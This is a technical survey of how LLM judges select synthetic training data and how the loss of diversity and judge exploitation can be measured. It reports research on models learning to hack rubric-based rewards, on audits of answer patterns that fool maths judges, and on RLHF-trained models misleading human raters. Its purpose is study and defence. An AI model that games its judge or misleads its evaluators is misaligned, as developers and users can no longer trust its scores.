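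A better test of the judge is to draw two training sets from the same pool, one by score and one at random. *OpenCodeInstruct* (2025) did this with a pool of 5 million coding examples. It trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 500,000 random examples and another on 500,000 that a judge had given the top score of 5.

| Selection | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
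| Random | 82.9 | 77.8 | 81.0 | 70.1 |
| Judge's top score | 84.8 | 80.5 | 82.3 | 71.4 |

The judge's selection did better on all four benchmarks, which run the code, but the gain was small, about three problems on HumanEval. The "plus" versions add stricter tests to the same problems, so they aren't independent confirmation. Selecting examples by whether the code passed model-written tests was only slightly better than random selection.

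Results on smaller datasets are similar. In *Beyond Sample-Level Feedback* (2025), training on 4,000 examples chosen with GPT-4o-mini worked better than training on random examples and about as well as training on the full set, which was more than twice as large. No filtered set beat the full set, so the rejected examples still had some value. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared selection by DeepSeek-V3 with random selection as the training set grew. Selection by the judge worked better overall, but random selection sometimes matched or beat it at intermediate sizes. Scores rose at first, fell as poorer examples were added, and recovered once there was enough data. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* concludes that quality matters most when data is scarce and that quantity may matter more as the dataset grows.

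Some of this narrowing is unavoidable when the pool is fixed. If a developer takes 9,000 examples from a pool of 10,000, the judge's selection and a random one will share about 90% of their examples. If the developer can generate a larger pool, the judge can still reject many examples, as in *OpenCodeInstruct*, where an advantage remained at 500,000 examples. None of these comparisons selected a constant share of the pool as it grew, so they don't show whether the advantage lasts.

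More data can hurt when the selector is weak. In one of Feng and colleagues' simulations, a model trained on about 10,000 selected examples did better than models trained on larger sets. A likely reason is that the first examples mostly reduce random error, while later ones make the model fit the selector's bias more closely.

A judge also can't help much if it gives most examples the same score. *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction* (2025) reports a test in which the judge gave its top score to 55,530 examples when only 54,888 were needed. Its scores could exclude some examples but couldn't rank the rest. Wen and Mou note in *ICLHerd* (2026) that random selection is a strong baseline for language models. This may be partly because a random sample keeps roughly the same mix of topics as the pool.

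### What lost variety costs the trained model

Havrilla and colleagues' 2024 survey concluded that the quality of training data matters most for tasks that resemble the data, and its diversity matters most for tasks that don't. A developer who tests a model only on familiar tasks may therefore not notice that selection has reduced the data's diversity.

Amin and colleagues found one such drawback even with a filter that makes no mistakes. Training on correct answers alone raised the share of MBPP training problems that the model solved in one attempt from 22.7% to 62.6%, but the share it solved at least once in 32 attempts stayed at about 69%. The model became more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes, but it didn't learn to solve new ones, presumably because the filter left no examples of them. Sending the failed problems to an outside source raised the 32-attempt share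 to 84%.

Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, tested how the number of models that generate synthetic data affects the models trained on it. They took about 15,000 questions with human answers and had either one Llama model or four different models write new answers. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on each version. No judge selected the answers, so the results show the effect of relying on a single source but not the effect of selection.

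Output variety was measured by the perplexity of the fine-tuned models' answers under the original model, with higher perplexity indicating more variety. For the 8-billion-parameter model, perplexity was 1.30 before fine-tuning. It fell to 1.26 after fine-tuning on data from one source, but rose to 1.38 with several sources and 2.68 with human answers. Using several sources therefore avoided the loss of variety but recovered only a small part of the variety in human writing. Models fine-tuned on several sources also predicted human text better than those fine-tuned on one.

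The models also compared news summaries, a test that matters for loops in which the trained model becomes the next judge. A self-preference score of zero means the judge doesn't favour Llama's summaries over the others. The smaller model scored 0.258 before fine-tuning, 0.193 after training on synthetic data from one source, 0.159 with several sources and −0.013 with human data. Even synthetic data from one source reduced self-preference, perhaps partly because the fine-tuned model no longer wrote quite like the original Llama, whose summaries it was judging.

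The effect of variety on resistance to harmful requests depended on which models wrote the data. Schaffelder and Gatt counted answers to jailbreak prompts that were both harmful and well written. Among four versions of the smaller model, the one trained on a single small source gave 36.3% of these answers, more than its equal share of 25%. With the 70-billion-parameter model, multi-source data led to more of these answers as the source models got larger. Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that data from large models with different safety behavior may give conflicting signals. Llama 3.1 70B graded all the answers, with no human check. Mixing sources changes style and safety training as well as variety, so variety alone may not explain the results.

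### Where useful filtering becomes harmful

How accurate a selector needs to be depends on the generator. *DKL*'s filter, which removed about 71% of the ill-formed question-answer pairs, kept 69% of all pairs. It must therefore have kept at least 69% of the well-formed ones, so its breakdown point would be about 70% or higher. A filter like that can do a lot of good with a generator that is wrong half the time. When the generator is nearly always right, a filter has few mistakes left to remove, and its main effect may be to discard good examples it doesn't like. (*DKL* filtered test questions, so the figures are only a guide to training data.)

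Stricter selection helps only if it lowers the ratio of wrong to right examples among those kept. A judge that keeps 9% of right answers and 4.5% of wrong ones has the same breakdown point as one that keeps 90% and 45%, but it needs ten times as many candidates and can lose more of the pool's rare types. Stricter selection is harmful when the highest scores mostly come from the judge's errors, as with the phrase that adds 20 undeserved points.

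When selection runs for several rounds, the judge needs to be accurate on examples that its earlier selections have influenced. The breakdown point of Zhou's ordinary judge fell from 60% to 52% during training, so a developer has to remeasure φ and ψ as the loop runs.

Those measurements need a check that plays no part in selection, such as hidden tests or human labels. In the example with a true value of 10, the estimate moves closer to the selector's belief in every round, so the selector's approval keeps rising even after the error starts to grow. Only a check against the true value would show that the loop should have stopped after two rounds. *WizardCoder* used a development set as this kind of check to decide when to stop.

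## How can exploitation and lost diversity be measured?

Suppose a pool contains a thousand maths problems, all with correct answers. In one, Maya cycles 24 km in two hours, and in another, a cargo ship sails 90 km in three. The names, vehicles, numbers and phrasing vary, but a model can find the speed in every problem just by dividing the distance by the time. A person would notice the repetition after reading ten problems, but most measures of diversity would not detect it because they compare wording or subject matter.

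### What common measures of diversity miss

The simplest measure counts n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words:

distinct-n = number of different n-grams ÷ total number of n-grams.

"Maya cycles 24 km in two hours" and "Omar drives 90 km in two hours" contain six word pairs each and share three of them. That leaves nine different pairs out of twelve, so distinct-2 is 0.75. New names and vehicles keep the score high by adding new pairs. The measure can also underrate a varied set. Many competition problems open with "Find the smallest positive integer n such that", which contains seven word pairs. If every problem in a large set has 20 words and opens this way, distinct-2 can't exceed about 0.63, however different the mathematics.

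Another common measure uses embeddings. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, and texts it treats as similar get vectors that point in nearly the same direction. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles, and

mean pairwise distance = average of (1 − cosine similarity) over all pairs.

Embeddings usually reflect subject matter, so the cyclist and the cargo ship are some distance apart. The mean distance also changes little when many types of example are lost. In a big pool with 100 equally common and completely unrelated types, it is 0.99. If 90 of those types disappear, it only falls to 0.90.

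The effective number of types would fall from 100 to 10. With p as the share of each type, it is

exp(−Σ p log p).

But someone has to define the types first, and the effective number depends on that definition. If the speed problems are split equally among 20 kinds of vehicle, the effective number is 20 when the types are vehicles and 1 when the types are skills, because all the problems test the same skill.

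The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, introduced, replaces fixed types with degrees of similarity. It starts from a table K that gives the similarity of every pair of examples, with 1 for identical examples. If λ stands for the eigenvalues of K divided by the number of examples, the score is

exp(−Σ λ log λ).

The eigenvalues are never negative and add up to 1, so they can be used in place of the type shares. For two problems with similarity 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, and the Vendi score is 1.38. When similarity is 1 within each type and 0 between types, the score equals the effective number of types.

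The result depends heavily on the similarity function. The table gives the scores for the thousand speed problems if every pair has the same similarity.

| Similarity of any two problems | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 63 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 6.6 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

A function that compares wording might produce the first row, while one that compares skills should produce the last.

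*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann et al., 2026) tested 21 embedding-based measures on sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. In each of three tests, the sets differed in only one way: the number of topics, how evenly the sentences covered the topics, or how far apart the topics were. A good measure would rank the sets correctly in all three. The best measure overall, which uses a graph linking the embeddings, had an average rank correlation of 0.88 with the true order, compared with 0.77 for the Vendi score. Mean pairwise distance, the most popular measure, did worse than both in every test, and Su and colleagues advise against using it. The choice of embedding model also matters, because the measures couldn't detect differences in topic when they used a model that captures writing style.

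A single number also may not show which types are disappearing. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to a family of effective numbers that differ in how much weight they give to rare types. After five rounds of selection, the shares in the four-type pool were 69%, 25%, 6% and 0.5%. The version that counts every surviving type equally is still 4, because it falls only when a type goes extinct. The usual version is 2.2. The version that depends only on the largest share, and so measures dominance by one type, is about 1.5.

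Some researchers compare examples by their reasoning or their effect on training instead of by the text of the question. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) calculates separate Vendi scores for a dataset's questions and for the reasoning used to answer them, then divides the reasoning score by the question score. For the speed problems, this ratio should be well below 1. *Prismatic Synthesis* (2025) compares the gradients that examples produce, meaning the changes each would make to a model's parameters in training. Two problems that teach the same thing should have similar gradients, even if their stories differ.

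### R-Diverse and the illusion of diversity

In R-Zero, the challenger loses reward for writing questions that resemble others in the same batch. *R-Diverse* (Li, He et al., 2026) found that this repetition penalty fell during training even though the questions became more repetitive. The paper calls this a diversity illusion and distinguishes two forms. In the local form, questions differ within a batch but repeat those from earlier rounds. In the surface form, they differ in wording but need the same reasoning. One published group contains three questions about arranging the letters of "MATHEMATICS" with no two vowels adjacent, identical except for openings such as "Find the number of ways" and "How many ways can you".

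The R-Diverse method compares skills by turning each question into code. A coding model writes a short Python function that solves the question. It makes the numbers inputs to the function and replaces names such as "apples" with letters. An embedding model for code then turns the function into a vector. All thousand speed problems should reduce to one input divided by another, so their vectors should be almost identical.

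R-Diverse also stores the vectors of earlier questions, provided that the solver's answers to them agreed neither too much nor too little. A new question loses reward according to its highest similarity to any stored question and its average similarity to all of them:

memory penalty = 0.5 × max(0, highest − 0.5) + 0.5 × max(0, average − 0.25).

The first term discourages copies, and the second discourages questions that aren't exact copies but still resemble existing ones. If the highest similarity is 0.9 and the average is 0.35, the penalty is 0.25. The largest possible reward for difficulty is 0.5 in this version, so the penalty removes half of it. A second penalty, which also uses the code vectors, discourages repetition within the batch. To prevent forgetting, 30% of the solver's training questions come from earlier rounds.

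Li and colleagues compared R-Diverse with R-Zero and three other self-play methods. Absolute Zero checks answers by running code, SPIRAL trains models through competitive games, and Socratic-Zero gets its questions from an external model. In the table, the maths score is the average of seven tests, and the overall score averages that figure with the scores on three general reasoning tests.

| Training | 4B maths | 4B overall | 8B maths | 8B overall |
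|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 27.1 | 49.2 | 34.5 |
| Absolute Zero | 46.4 | 33.6 | 52.7 | 39.0 |
| SPIRAL | 47.0 | 34.2 | n/a | n/a |
| R-Zero | 49.1 | 34.6 | 54.7 | 38.7 |
| Socratic-Zero | n/a | n/a | 56.1 | 39.2 |
| R-Diverse, three rounds | 50.7 | 36.3 | 55.4 | 40.3 |
| R-Diverse, five rounds | 52.6 | 36.7 | 56.5 | 40.8 |

After three rounds, R-Diverse leads R-Zero in maths by only 1.6 points with the smaller model and 0.7 with the larger. The gap then grows because R-Zero gets worse. By the fifth round, R-Zero's smaller model has dropped to 42.9, about where it started, while R-Diverse is still improving. This improvement is less certain than R-Zero's decline, because more than half of R-Diverse's gain between the third and fifth rounds comes from two AIME competition tests of 30 problems each. Its score on one of these tests fell from 11.7 to 2.2 in a single earlier round.

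Both parts of the method seem to help. Removing the memory component lowered the smaller model's average maths score by 3.0 points, and replacing the skill comparison lowered it by 2.1.

The evidence that the questions became more varied is weaker, because three of the five diversity measures use the same code vectors that the challenger was trained to keep apart. A challenger could score better on all three by finding questions whose code looks different but that require no new skills.

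For a fourth measure, GPT-4o compared each new question with its three nearest predecessors. The share it judged to be duplicates rose from 71% to 84% with R-Zero and fell from 59% to 53% with R-Diverse. The challenger's reward did not depend on GPT-4o's judgments, which makes them better evidence. But the code vectors were also used to select the predecessors, so GPT-4o could have missed duplicates that the vectors placed far apart. GPT-4o's instructions also favoured "duplicate" in doubtful cases, so the comparison between methods is more reliable than the percentages themselves.

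The skill comparison applies to fewer tasks than an ordinary embedding. Li and colleagues note that it may not suit tasks that are hard to express as code. It also doesn't check quality. The coding model is prompted to guess what a flawed question meant, so a nonsensical question can still count as new.

### Comparing the score with a held-out measure

Exploitation requires the same caution. A developer can track the score used for selection beside a held-out measure, one that has no influence on what the loop keeps, and look for the two to diverge. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, and defines reward hacking as growth in the average bias. If a held-out judge has its own bias, and noise averages out, then

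gap between the scores = selecting judge's bias − held-out judge's bias.

If the held-out judge's bias stays constant, any growth in the gap comes from the selecting judge. If both biases grow equally, the gap doesn't change and the exploitation goes undetected.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used this test while training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to answer medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini supplying the rewards. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored the model on questions from a different dataset. Both scores rose at first. Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. In a parallel experiment on science questions, Claude's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

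A fixed bias in either judge shifts all of that judge's scores by the same amount, so it can't explain why one judge's scores rise while the other's fall. A widening gap is weaker evidence of exploitation when both judges' scores are still rising. Suppose quality improves from 40 to 60, one judge's scores match it exactly, and a stricter judge's scores are half as high. The gap grows from 20 to 30 without any exploitation.

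*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* looks more closely at what the model has just learned. It takes the rubric criteria that the training judge newly credits at each checkpoint and calculates

exploitation rate = weight of those that all three reference judges reject ÷ weight of all those newly credited.

With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. These figures are probably too low, because the count misses a bad credit if even one reference judge makes the same mistake.

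The same experiments tested a warning sign that needs no second judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the developer measures how much less probable those answers are without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the model learns what the rubric rewards. Its correlation with the reference judges' scores was 0.91 to 0.97, and its best value came within 100 training steps of theirs in all four runs. It can suggest when to stop training but can't identify which answers are bad.

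### Choosing the held-out measure

Ground truth is the best measure where it exists, as in Zhou's hidden check of maths answers, but accuracy estimates from small samples are noisy. If about half the answers are correct, an estimate from 200 answers has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, so a five-point fall between two separate samples could easily be chance. Using the same questions each time reduces this noise.

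Human ratings can cover tasks with no answer key, but outputs that mislead the scorer may also mislead people. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. Training raised their approval by 6 to 14 percentage points across three experiments but hardly changed correctness. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of answers people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another.

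These raters took no part in the training, so their mistakes show that holding a measure out doesn't make its errors independent. The time limits probably contributed to the mistakes, since the people who supplied the correct answers for the passages had unlimited time. The programming raters could run the code and write their own tests, but they still accepted many faulty programs.

A judge from another model family is cheaper, but it can share the selecting judge's errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of answers with known winners. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The errors of leading models and smaller open models had a correlation of only 0.07, but the smaller models were right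 just 66% of the time.

A held-out judge can also signal exploitation where there is none. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially related models, and underrate more accurate ones. If the generator becomes more accurate than the held-out judge, the judge may start rejecting correct answers it can't produce itself.

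A small set of labelled examples can correct for such errors. Rearranging the earlier formula for the pass rate gives

accuracy = (pass rate − FPR) ÷ (1 − FNR − FPR).

Suppose a held-out judge accepts 90% of right answers, 20% of wrong ones and 55% of all answers. Then 50% of the answers are right. If some rounds later the judge still accepts 90% of right answers and 55% of all answers, but accepts 40% of wrong ones, only 30% of the answers are right. The labels used to estimate the judge's error rates therefore have to cover recent output. They also have to be separate from any examples used to tune the judge, since Wahi's judge agreed with 80% of the scores on its tuning cases but only 51.9% on the full suite.

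### Predicting which weakness a model will find

Held-out measures detect exploitation only once it has begun. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict exploitation before reinforcement learning started. They studied judges that compare a maths answer with the correct one, and 14 known kinds of response that contain no real mathematics but that some of these judges accept.

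A model can learn such a pattern only if it produces the pattern and the judge rewards it. The audit therefore measures both rates and multiplies them:

exposure = responses per training step × share showing the pattern × share of those the judge accepts.

With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 1% of them and passes the judge 90% of the time is rewarded about 2.3 times per step. A pattern that appears in 4% and passes 60% of the time is rewarded about 6.1 times, so the audit predicts that the model will exploit the second pattern first, even though the judge rejects it at a higher rate.

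Without added training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model produced these patterns only 19 times in 174,760 responses, so Lyu and colleagues added them to its fine-tuning data at different rates. Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs, which used seven judges. In all 12, the pattern with the highest exposure was exploited first. Ranking the patterns by the judge's acceptance rate alone identified the first one exploited in six of these runs, and ranking them by the model's production rate alone did so in two.

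Exposure was less clearly better at predicting whether a pattern would be exploited at all. AUROC, the standard measure here, is the probability that an exploited pattern gets a higher score than an unexploited one, and guessing gives 0.5. Exposure reached 0.974 and acceptance alone 0.937. Predictions that assumed less accurate judges are easier to exploit scored 0.379, worse than guessing. One judge with 97.9% accuracy was exploited in all three runs on hard problems, while the 93.3% accurate model it came from was exploited in one.

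Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. The training method compares each response with seven others to the same question, so an undeserved reward has more influence when most of the others fail. This is a concern for loops designed to find difficult questions.

The predictions also held in six further runs with only two patterns, which made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning data. In four other runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked one pattern by rule, and exposure correctly predicted the first pattern exploited in three of them. But the evidence comes from one small model, whole-number maths answers and patterns planted by the researchers. In the main runs, planted responses replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples.

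Exposure doesn't predict what happens after the first exploit. In several runs, the first exploit was later displaced by a pattern that the judge accepted more often. The same could happen in an evolving pool. The 4% pattern starts four times as common as the 1% pattern, but if new examples always inherit their parent's pattern, the rarer one gains on it by a factor of 1.5 each round and overtakes it in the fourth.

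Auditing for listed patterns misses weaknesses that nobody has listed, such as a type of convincing arithmetic mistake. A developer could look for these by checking whether the answers in a random sample of the generator's output are correct, then taking the wrong answers that the judge accepts and sorting them by type. Each type's share of the whole sample estimates how often the generator produces that type of wrong answer multiplied by how often the judge accepts it.

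## Which changes to selection keep quality and diversity?

A developer who measures both judge exploitation and loss of diversity can stop a loop before they do much harm, but a different selection rule might let it run longer. Most proposed rules protect diversity by limiting which examples compete or by favoring rare kinds, and few make the judge harder to exploit.

### Competition within cells

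Quality-diversity search, a branch of evolutionary computation, looks for a good example of every kind instead of the single best example. A widely used algorithm for it, MAP-Elites, divides the possible examples into a grid of cells called the archive. For coding problems, the grid might have a row for each topic and a column for each level of difficulty. Each cell holds only the best example found so far, and the algorithm repeats four steps:

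1. Draw an example from the archive at random.
2. Alter it to make a new example.
3. Score the new example and work out which cell it belongs in.
4. If that cell is empty, put the new example there. If it is occupied, keep whichever example scores higher.

With one cell per topic, graph problems compete only with other graph problems, so string problems can't displace them even if the Coder solves string problems three times as often. In the pool with rewards of 1.0, 0.8, 0.5 and 0, four cells would keep the effective number of types at 4 for as long as the loop ran. However, a quarter of the parents would always come from the type the judge scores lowest.

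MAP-Elites normally needs measurements that a program can make, such as a robot's height and speed. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) replaced these with a language model's judgements so that the algorithm could work on creative writing. One task was to write short stories about a spy and a politician. The grid ran from romance to horror on one axis and from happy to tragic endings on the other. The program made each new story by prompting a generator with existing ones and having it continue the series.

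A language model was then asked whether each text was a good story on the requested topic, and the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" gave the quality score. The model was also asked to choose between labels such as "romance" and "horror", and the probabilities of those labels determined the story's cell in the grid. Equal steps in these probabilities didn't match equal changes in the stories, so the researchers made the cells narrower towards the ends of each scale.

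The method with cells was compared with four others over 2,000 steps and five runs. The most relevant alternative kept a pool of the 100 highest-scoring texts, regardless of kind. The comparison used the QD score, which adds up the best quality score in each cell, so empty cells contribute nothing. The method with cells significantly outperformed the alternatives and filled more of the grid with high-scoring texts. In one comparison of stories from a neutral cell, the story in the quality-only pool left out the spy, while the method with cells found a more relevant story.

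The language model's scores both guided the search and determined the QD score, so exploiting the model would have raised the QD score too. To check for this, the researchers had people rate some of the final texts for quality and kind, and these ratings agreed reasonably well with the model's. The researchers evaluated the texts as creative writing and suggested training data only as a possible future use.

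### What happens inside a cell

The researchers did see exploitation with a different scorer. They report that, on text, pre-trained surrogate models, which estimate quality in place of a direct evaluation, were more prone to reward hacking than a language model answering questions. This is a reason to prefer the language model, but it doesn't show that the model is safe from exploitation.

Cells can make exploitation worse because each one keeps the highest-scoring example it has received. Suppose quality and the judge's error each have a standard deviation of 1, and a cell receives 100 independent candidates. The highest-scoring candidate scores about 2.5 standard deviations above average, so its quality and its error are each 1.77 above average. Keeping the top 10% of a pool would leave an average error of 1.24. The winner also keeps its inflated score until another candidate beats it,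 so the cell may reject a better example with an accurate score. Periodically rescoring the kept examples would remove the random error but not the judge's biases.

A pool can therefore look varied and still be full of exploits. For example, suppose the phrase that adds 20 undeserved points appears by chance in one example in 1,000. If there are 20 cells and each receives 1,000 candidates, the phrase will reach about 13 cells by chance, and no example without it will ever replace it there. If new examples copy the phrase from their parents, it will soon reach the other seven cells. The grid would then cover 20 topics, but every example in it would contain the phrase.

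Selection can also be exploited when a model assigns the cells. The model might label a romance that mentions a graveyard as horror, and if the horror cell is empty, the story gets in without any competition. How the cells are defined matters just as much, since sorting the speed problems by vehicle would fill every cell with problems that test the same skill.

Making examples compete only within their own cell addresses the loss of diversity, but a developer who also wants to prevent exploitation has to change how examples are scored. For maths problems, the judge could solve each one before seeing the proposed answer, as in Zhou's experiments. The two changes don't interfere with each other, because cells don't affect how an example is scored. But if the judge can't solve any problem in a difficult cell, that cell will be empty, and the developer has to accept the gap or find a better check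 for that topic.

### Alternating between judges

Cells require someone to decide in advance which kinds of example to protect. Using judges with different preferences may avoid that. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, the loop works as in Ferbach and colleagues' model, except that a program chooses the judge for each pick at random, using the first with probability q and the second otherwise. If the judges' rewards are r₁ and r₂ and each group of candidates is large,

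new share = old share × [q × exp(r₁) ÷ (average of exp(r₁)) + (1 − q) × exp(r₂) ÷ (average of exp(r₂))].

The two averages protect rare types, a correction that selection by a single fixed judge lacks. If q is a half, the first judge selects half the training set however few of its favourites are left, so each remaining favourite is chosen more often. Suppose there are two types, and each judge scores its own favourite 1 and the other type 0. If the first judge's favourite has fallen to 10% of the pool, the next round raises it to 13.6%.

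The paper proves that the loop can settle into a stable mixture of the two judges' favourites. The main conditions are:

- the judges' near-best examples form two separate groups, and both groups are in the pool at the start;
- every example outside those groups loses share in every round;
- each judge scores the other's favourites well below its own.

Suppose the scores are constant within each group and each judge scores the other's favourites lower by Δ. With κ = exp(−Δ), the first group's eventual share lies between

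(q − κ) ÷ (1 − κ) and q ÷ (1 − κ),

as long as q is above κ and below 1 − κ. With equal use of the judges and a Δ of 1, each group is certain to keep at least 21% of the pool. With a Δ of 5, the limits are 49.7% and 50.3%, so a developer can set the mixture by choosing q. A judge used only 30% of the time needs a Δ of more than 1.2 before the theorem guarantees its favourites any share at all.

### Better coverage with more judges

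The paper repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with rewards that each favoured one class of image. The table gives results after 25 rounds, with the entropy of the classes converted into an effective number of classes, out of ten. FID measures the distance from real images, so lower is better.

| Judges | Effective number of classes | FID |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1.0 | 100.0 |
| Two, used 30% and 70% of the time | 1.0 | 83.2 |
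| Two, used equally | 3.0 | 77.6 |
| Three, used equally | 3.9 | 64.2 |
| Five, used equally | 5.4 | 35.9 |

Adding judges clearly helped, but each judge favored a different class, so five would be expected to cover more classes than one. The 30–70 result is more surprising because the pool collapsed almost completely, whereas a mixture in those proportions would have an effective number of 1.8. This collapse is consistent with the theorem if the judges' scores differ too little, and imperfect retraining may also have contributed. A developer therefore can't rely on occasionally using a second judge to preserve examples that the main judge scores low.

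Another experiment used three existing models that score images for appeal or for matching a description. FID was between 60 and 72 with one scorer, between 52 and 58 with two, and about 44 with all three. When a pair did not include the aesthetic scorer, the images' aesthetic scores became almost as uniform as with a single scorer. Alternating between judges seems to preserve only the differences those judges disagree about.

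The closest test to an LLM training loop used Qwen-2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. In each of 30 rounds, the model wrote 500 continuations, and a helpfulness reward model, a safety classifier or an equal mixture of the two selected the training data. Selecting for one quality made the other worse, while the mixture kept both competitive. The mixture also kept the model better at predicting held-out text and its output more diverse. Distinct-2, the share of word pairs that are unique, was about 0.60 with the mixture and 0.47 to 0.49 with one scorer. But the same models selected the data and scored the results for helpfulness and safety, so the experiment doesn't show whether the scores came from exploiting those models.

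Alternating between judges need not add much compute, since each group of candidates needs only one judge. Finding judges that disagree in useful ways may be harder.

### When a compromise takes over

The condition that everything outside the two groups loses share can easily fail. Suppose the first judge scores the four types 1.0, 0.8, 0.5 and 0, the second scores them 0, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0, and the program uses the two judges equally often. The first and last types are the judges' favourites, so only they would survive if the theorem applied.

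The two middle types gain about 4% on the end types in every round, until each makes up half the pool. With equal shares at the start, exp(r) averages 1.90 for both judges, so a type at either end has a multiplier of (2.72 + 1) ÷ (2 × 1.90) = 0.98, and a middle type has one of (2.23 + 1.65) ÷ (2 × 1.90) = 1.02. The paper calls examples that gain in this way an "additional compromise basin" and says the analysis should include them among the surviving groups.

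This happened in one of the paper's simulations, in which each judge preferred points close to its own target. When the targets were far apart, the loop kept a cluster at each one, but when they were less than about 2 units apart, the clusters merged into a single cluster between the targets.

Small differences in score can change the result. If both judges scored the middle types 0.1 lower, at 0.7 and 0.4, the middle types would vanish and the two judges' favourites would each make up half the pool. Each judge's average score would fall from 0.525 at the start to 0.5, while a pool of middle types would average 0.55 with either judge. The middle types would vanish because exp(r) rises faster at higher scores, so a high score from one judge can outweigh moderate scores from both.

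The paper also proves that the stable mixture is a fair bargain between the judges, in the sense that it maximises a weighted product of their gains. The proof compares only mixtures of the two favourites, so it doesn't rule out a compromise that both judges would prefer.

### Alternating compared with requiring agreement

A developer with two judges could also keep an example only when both pick it. If the judges pick independently from the same large group, the example's share is multiplied by a factor proportional to exp(r₁ + r₂), as it would be with a single judge whose score was the sum of the two. The table compares the two rules for the original four types.

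| Rounds | Alternating: each middle type | Alternating: each end type | Agreement: each middle type | Agreement: each end type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 10 | 30% | 20% | 48% | 2% |
| 20 | 35% | 15% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 49% | 0.8% | 50% | under 0.001% |

Both rules end with the middle types, but agreement reaches them about seven times as fast. After 20 rounds of alternation, the effective number of types is still 3.7, compared with 1.1 for the single judge in the earlier example. Over five or ten rounds, alternation would lose very little of the variety among these types, even though the theorem's condition isn't met.

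Alternation also protects the two middle types better. If the first judge raised its score for one of them by 0.01, that type would eventually take over the whole pool under the agreement rule, but under alternation the split would shift only to 55% and 45%.

Agreement is better than alternation at excluding examples that one judge overrates and the other correctly scores low. If a phrase adds 1 to the first judge's score and the second judge rightly takes off 2, the total falls under agreement and the phrase disappears. Under alternation, the first judge keeps choosing it, and it settles at about 29% of the pool, because the correction that preserves rare topics also preserves rare exploits. The phrase would take over the pool under both rules if the second judge were indifferent to it.

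Zhou's figures show the same trade-off for pass/fail judges. Before training, using the panel's three judges in turn would have let through 63% of the wrong answers, compared with 44% if all three had to accept. Requiring agreement also kept fewer right answers, 75% compared with 89%, and needed up to three verdicts per example. Alternating judges therefore addresses lost diversity, while requiring agreement gives some protection against exploitation but reduces variety. Neither method helps when all the judges make the same mistake.

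### Equal draws from clusters

Developers can have a program find topics instead of defining them by hand. *CROWDSELECT* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) chose 1,000 training examples from a collection of 100,000 instructions with answers from 19 models. It grouped the instructions into ten clusters using their embeddings, then took equal numbers of the highest-ranked instructions from each cluster, so a topic with 1% of the collection could supply 10% of the training set.

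The ranking combined three measures, all based on reward models' scores for the 19 answers. Difficulty is high when the average score is low. Separability is the variance of the scores. Stability is high when larger models in the same family score better than smaller ones. The highest-scoring answer to each selected instruction became the training target.

With the full method, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct scored 7.10 out of 10 on MT-Bench and 85.5 on Arena-Hard, which compares a model's answers with those of a fixed reference model. The best earlier selection methods reached 6.39 and 81.6. The table below lists the Arena-Hard scores for each ranking separately, to help show how much of the improvement came from the clusters. The first column appears to involve no clustering.

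| Ranking within clusters | No clusters | 10 clusters | 20 clusters | 30 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 74.8 | 80.9 | 82.8 | 83.2 |
| Difficulty | 80.5 | 82.6 | 83.1 | 84.9 |
| Separability | 77.9 | 81.9 | 85.2 | 83.3 |
| Stability | 77.4 | 81.8 | 82.8 | 83.8 |

Random selection from ten clusters beat random selection from the whole collection by 6.1 points, and with 30 clusters it outscored every unclustered ranking in the table. Ranking by the three measures combined added another 4.6 points to the ten-cluster result. On MT-Bench, however, clustering raised the random selection's score by only 0.09, while the combined ranking added 0.66. Spreading the selection over topics takes little compute, so it makes sense to try it before using an elaborate ranking.

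Building the ranking from scratch would take a lot of computation, because the 19 models wrote 1.9 million answers and three reward models scored them. Li and colleagues avoided this by using an existing collection, but they acknowledge that the method could inherit the reward models' biases or invite reward hacking. Errors in the scores also increase the variance, so separability has the same weakness as *J-Zero*'s choice of tasks. DeepSeek-V3 graded both benchmarks. Its grades were within one point of human grades about 80% of the time, but this is a lenient test on Arena-Hard's five-step scale.

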